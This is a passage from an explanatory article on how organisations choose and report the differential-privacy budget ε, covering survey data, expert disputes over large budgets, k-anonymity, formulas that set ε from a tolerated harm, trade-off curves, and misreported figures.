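Khavkin and Toch also recorded how each organisation or research team justified its ε:

| Reason given | Companies (32) | Governments and non-profits (10) | Academic studies (81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 48 |
| Arbitrary choice | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Common practice | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| Balance of accuracy and privacy | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Fixed accuracy or privacy requirement | 5 | 4 | 5 |
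| Policy, law or ethics | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Justifying ε by common practice, as Apple did when it relied on values from research, can be circular, because 61 of the 81 academic studies gave either no reason for their ε or an arbitrary one. Israel's Ministry of Health looked at earlier releases, aimed for a total ε below 10, and published its birth data with ε = 9.98.

The fixed requirement is often a level of accuracy. Google needed an average error of about 3% for its statistics on how people travel, and the energy company Recurve chose its ε to achieve an error of 1%. The Census Bureau used a similar approach for the 2020 census. A deployer who chooses ε this way learns which value the task needs, but not whether that value protects anyone.

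Policies and laws rarely specify a value for ε in the examples Khavkin and Toch quote. The exception is Microsoft's internal policy, which allows at most ε = 4 for each user's data over six months. The Census Bureau justified its settings for statistics on graduates' earnings by quoting a legal duty to use "appropriate" techniques to keep personally identifiable information out of published data. That wording leaves the choice of ε to the agency.

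### The dispute over large budgets

Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, argue that a large ε defeats the purpose of differential privacy. Statisticians traditionally protected data by trial and error, measuring disclosure risk after each attempt. A formal guarantee was supposed to make this testing unnecessary. With a large ε, the guarantee rules out so little that someone has to test the data anyway. Most deployers still call their data "DP-protected" and see no need for tests.

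Desfontaines, who writes the blog *Ted is writing things*, replies that when a small ε would make the results useless, organisations rarely withhold the data and usually publish it using an improvised method with no finite ε. He would rather have a large bound than none. He quotes John Abowd, the Census Bureau's former chief scientist, who says that agencies should first "go from infinite to bounded privacy loss" and then work on lowering it.

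Cyffers argues that privacy itself is hard to measure, and that differential privacy only makes the difficulty visible. People are poor judges of privacy risks. Few would guess that postcode, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87% of people in the 1990 US census. She thinks that anyone who proposes an alternative should have to show that it works. She also thinks that focusing on the smallest possible ε encourages researchers to change the accounting instead of improving privacy.

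All of them accept that the theorem excludes little when ε is large. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez also say that deployers must test the protection whenever ε is above zero. This is too strong, because at ε = 0.1 no attack can raise anyone's confidence about a person's presence in the data by more than 2.5 percentage points, and a test could not reveal a larger risk unless the software had a bug. Their argument does hold for values of ε like those used in the 2020 census, where the theorem allows an attacker to become nearly certain.

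Their complaint about the label is true of some deployments. Google wrote that it had improved text selection on Android phones "while ensuring that users' data stays private". Desfontaines lists the ε for this feature as "in the hundreds", with no exact figure or privacy unit. Even at ε = 100, an attacker's odds could grow by a factor of about 10⁴³. By contrast, the Census Bureau and LinkedIn ran attacks on their own data to help choose their parameters, according to Desfontaines.

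Cyffers partly agrees with this complaint. She says that if ε remains high after careful accounting, the developers have not yet achieved private learning. They can still deploy the system, but without claiming full privacy guarantees. She also points out that some tasks are incompatible with privacy. If an advertiser wants to predict which users will click on an ad and treats those clicks as the private data, an accurate model has to reveal the data it is supposed to protect. She considers using differential privacy for such tasks "privacy-washing".

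### What would organisations do instead?

Desfontaines's case depends on what an organisation would otherwise do with the data. The American ban on noise in official statistics supports him, since the agencies' remaining methods have no finite ε. But a reassuring label might lead an organisation to collect or publish data it would otherwise have left alone. A large ε is then worse than the alternative, which is no privacy loss at all. Cyffers warns that treating privacy merely as a means to collect more data can legitimise harmful projects.

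Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez prefer k-anonymity, which requires each combination of identifying details, such as age, sex and postcode, to appear in at least k records. An attacker who knows someone's details then has at most a 1/k chance of picking the right record. They argue that this limit is meaningful for every k above 1, whereas the limit from differential privacy loses meaning as ε grows.

k-anonymity does not limit the risk from repeated releases. Suppose two hospitals each publish records with k = 5, and a patient has visited both. Each release hides the patient among five people, but if only one person could belong to both groups, an attacker who combines the releases can identify the patient. Even a single release can reveal a diagnosis if all five people in a group share it, so the publisher needs further conditions on the sensitive details. For a single table, 1/k, the maximum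 chance of matching a person to the right record, is easier to interpret than a large ε in differential privacy, but an organisation that publishes regularly needs a rule for adding up the risks across releases.

Desfontaines adds that weak differential privacy is easier to repair than k-anonymity. If someone finds an attack on a system with a large ε, the deployer can lower ε until the theorem rules the attack out. With k-anonymity, raising k from 20 to 30 will not stop an attack that compares two releases, so the deployer may have to redesign the whole system.

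This repair protects only future releases, because data that are already public can't be recalled. Abowd's plan also assumes that organisations will lower their budgets over time, and the evidence for that is mixed. Khavkin and Toch found that ε had tended to rise among both companies and governments over the previous five years, although they had data on few deployments. Google, however, has strengthened the guarantees for the next-word prediction models in Gboard, its phone keyboard. According to Desfontaines, some of these models had a ρ between 0.25 and 1.86, and more recent ones are between 0.014 and 0.15.

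### When a small ε misleads

Cyffers's warning about accounting applies to small budgets. One of her examples is label differential privacy, which protects only the item a model learns to predict, such as a diagnosis, and treats everything else in the record as public. This makes ε smaller because the calculation leaves out most of the data. But if the model can accurately predict the diagnosis from the rest of the record, the rest is sensitive too.

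The choice between local and central figures also matters. To discover new words for Gboard, Google adds noise that gives a local ε of 10 for each word when it leaves the phone, but a central ε of 0.32, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, for someone who sees only the combined results. A rule that accepted only ε values below 1 would approve the system only if Google reported the central figure.

### Facts and values

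Better evidence could settle several disputed factual points: how well attacks work at large ε, what organisations would do without differential privacy, whether they lower their budgets over time, and how often they test their data. The attacks on trained models mostly failed, but Desfontaines himself calls the evidence limited and says researchers do not fully understand it.

Other points are about values. Desfontaines calls his preference for a weak proof over no proof an "opinionated philosophical stance". How much risk to accept in return for useful statistics, and who should decide, are also value judgements. Khavkin and Toch found no deployment that let people set their own ε, even in voluntary schemes such as Apple's, where this would be possible in principle.

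In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) asked 13 specialists to rate a set of statements in three anonymous rounds. The panel agreed that ε does not adequately measure how vulnerable data are to disclosure unless it is close to 0, and that even differentially private data need the same tests as other synthetic data. This supports Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez but does not settle the matter, because Domingo-Ferrer co-wrote the study and the panel considered only synthetic tables of records. Most of the invited experts also came from the editorial board of one privacy journal and the committee of one conference, so a panel from another part of the field might have voted differently.

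### Setting ε from a stated harm

A deployer can also calculate ε from the harm it wants to prevent. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, compare an attacker's odds of learning a sensitive fact about someone in the data with the odds if that person had stayed out. The ratio of these odds measures the risk of taking part. The deployer chooses B, the largest factor by which the published results may raise this ratio.

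In their version of the definition, neighbouring datasets differ by the presence of one person. Replacing a person who has a disease with one who does not therefore takes two steps, one to remove a record and one to add another. Each step can change the probability of the published result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the ratio can grow by at most $e^{2\varepsilon}$. Setting this equal to B gives

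$$\varepsilon=\tfrac12\ln B .$$

Pathiraja and Reiter apply the formula to a genetic study of Crohn's disease with 1,095 participants. About half of them had the disease, compared with 0.125% of the population. An attacker who knows these figures and knows that someone took part would put the odds that the person has the disease at about even. If the person had not taken part, the odds would be about 1 to 800. The ratio of the two odds is already about 800 before the study publishes anything.

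The agency in their example tolerates a fivefold increase for this attacker, who already has a strong reason to suspect participants. This gives ε = ½ ln 5, or about 0.805. For an attacker who doesn't know how common the disease is and assumes a 50% chance, it tolerates only a twofold increase, which gives ε = ½ ln 2, or about 0.347. The agency cannot know which attacker it will face, so it checks every possible starting ratio and uses the smallest ε, 0.347.

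The formula can also be used in reverse to find what an agency would have to tolerate to arrive at the medians that Khavkin and Toch found. The last column is for an attacker who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the person took part.

| ε | Tolerated increase in the odds ratio | Highest probability from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (academic median) | 1.2 times | 55% |
| 0.347 (Crohn's disease example) | 2 times | 67% |
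| 0.805 | 5 times | 83% |
| 2.7 (company median) | 221 times | 99.5% |
| 5.8 (government and non-profit median) | 109,000 times | 99.999% |

An agency would probably not write down a tolerance of 109,000. A deployer could object, as the Census Bureau's defenders do, that its ε covers many statistics while an attacker usually wants one fact. But the deployer would then have to say how much of that ε applies to that fact.

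The method applies to pure differential privacy, with no δ, and assumes that the attacker's beliefs about everyone else do not depend on the target. Pathiraja and Reiter note that this assumption can fail in a small dataset or when people's records are related. In a study of families, for example, one person's illness would change what an attacker believes about the rest of the family.

It also takes no account of accuracy. With ε = 0.347, a standard way of adding noise would change a single count of patients by about three people on average, which hardly matters in a study of 1,095. If the agency divided the same budget equally among 100 such counts, the average error in each would be about 290. Deployers with many statistics to publish therefore have a strong reason to start from accuracy. They could still calculate B afterwards and publish it, so that people could see how much privacy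 was given up for the required accuracy.

### Reporting a curve instead of one number

A single ε can also make a system look worse than it is. As in the audits of trained models, differential privacy limits how many of the people in the data an attacker can detect at a given false alarm rate. If that rate is a, the detection rate can be at most the smaller of

$$e^{\varepsilon}a+\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-e^{-\varepsilon}(1-a-\delta).$$

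A deployer who knows exactly how the noise works can often prove a lower limit for each false alarm rate. Plotted together, these limits form a trade-off curve, which the deployer could publish instead of one ε. For Gaussian noise with parameter ρ, the highest possible detection rate is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(a)+\sqrt{2\rho}\right),$$

where Φ is the same function as in the certificates for images.

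One of Google's Gboard models for American English shows how much the two can differ. Khavkin and Toch list it with ρ = 0.25, which they convert to ε = 4.8 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. If one treats its noise as ordinary Gaussian noise, the limits are as follows:

| False alarm rate | Highest detection rate, from ε and δ | Highest detection rate, from the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 99.2% | 5.3% |
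| 5% | 99.2% | 17% |

The curve rules out an attacker who detects nearly everyone with few mistakes, which ε = 4.8 alone does not, even though both describe the same model.

Cyffers recommends using more precise methods internally but still reporting ε and δ, because almost every variant of differential privacy converts to them. She thinks small losses in the conversion do not matter if readers look only at the order of magnitude. In the Gboard example, however, the conversion raises the limit at a 1% false alarm rate from 5.3% to 99.2%, which would change most people's view of the system. Curves are harder to rank, as she says, because when two cross, one system gives more protection against cautious attackers and the other against attackers who accept many false alarms. A deployer could avoid much of the problem by publishing ε, δ and the details of the noise, so that specialists can work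 out the curve.

### What goes undisclosed

Khavkin and Toch could not find an ε for four of the systems in their main table: Google's text selection, Mozilla's telemetry for the Firefox browser, LinkedIn's statistics on individual posts, and Uber's internal analysis, where the parameters vary by query. The true number of undisclosed budgets is probably higher, because they had already excluded 34 papers on applications whose descriptions were unclear or insufficient. Desfontaines keeps a separate list of about 15 projects, most of which lack a parameter or a privacy unit. The list includes two features of Google Maps and the Census Bureau's statistics on veterans' employment.

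Even a published ε can mislead. The table compares different figures for the same systems:

| System | One published ε | Another ε | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, since February 2023 | 0.998 | 0.72 | δ is 10⁻⁷ for one and 10⁻⁵ for the other |
| LinkedIn's list of top employers | 4.8 | 14.4 | Each change of job appears in three monthly reports |
| OhmConnect energy data | 0.84 | 4.72 | The lower figure comes from an error |

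The error in the last row concerns sampling. OhmConnect, which pays households to save electricity, shared data from a random sample of them with Recurve's help. If each household has probability q of entering the sample, the budget falls from ε to

$$\ln\!\left(1+q(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\right).$$

The project's technical paper instead multiplied ε = 6.8 by q = 0.124 and got 0.84. Desfontaines found the mistake and calculated the correct value, 4.72, which allows an attacker's odds to grow by a factor of 112 instead of 2.3. He also doubts that the formula applies, because the project did not draw its sample purely at random. If it does not apply, ε is still 6.8.

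### Registries and labels

In 2019 Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, and her colleagues Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan called for an Epsilon Registry, where organisations would publish their privacy budgets and explain their choices. They had interviewed 11 people from seven organisations that were using differential privacy in 2016. *We Need a Standard* (Dibia, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes several attempts to build such a registry, including Desfontaines's list and one from the privacy company Oblivious and OpenDP. The paper notes that entries in the Oblivious and OpenDP registry do not always state the privacy unit explicitly, although some include it under headings such as "scope".

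Dibia and colleagues want each system to carry a standard label, like a nutrition label. In 2024 they interviewed 12 experts from ten organisations about what it should contain. The experts agreed that ε, δ and the privacy unit are essential. They also discussed who adds the noise, how accurate the results are and how well the system resists attacks. They reached only limited agreement on what range of values is normal for some parameters, so readers might see an ε on a label without knowing whether it is high.

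This is compatible with the views of Pilgram and colleagues' panel. Organisations can publish both ε, because nobody can check the guarantee without it, and the results of attacks, because ε alone does not measure the risk. However, the researchers recruited most of the 12 experts from their own contacts and the OpenDP mailing list, so the panel was likely to favour differential privacy.

A label for specialists may not help the people whose data it describes. Dibia and colleagues cite research in which people with weak numerical skills struggled to understand explanations of the risk, though putting it in numbers helped others. They also cite studies in which Apple's privacy labels for iPhone apps were hard to find and sometimes misleading. Even with a label or a registry, someone would have had to check the calculation to catch OhmConnect's mistake.
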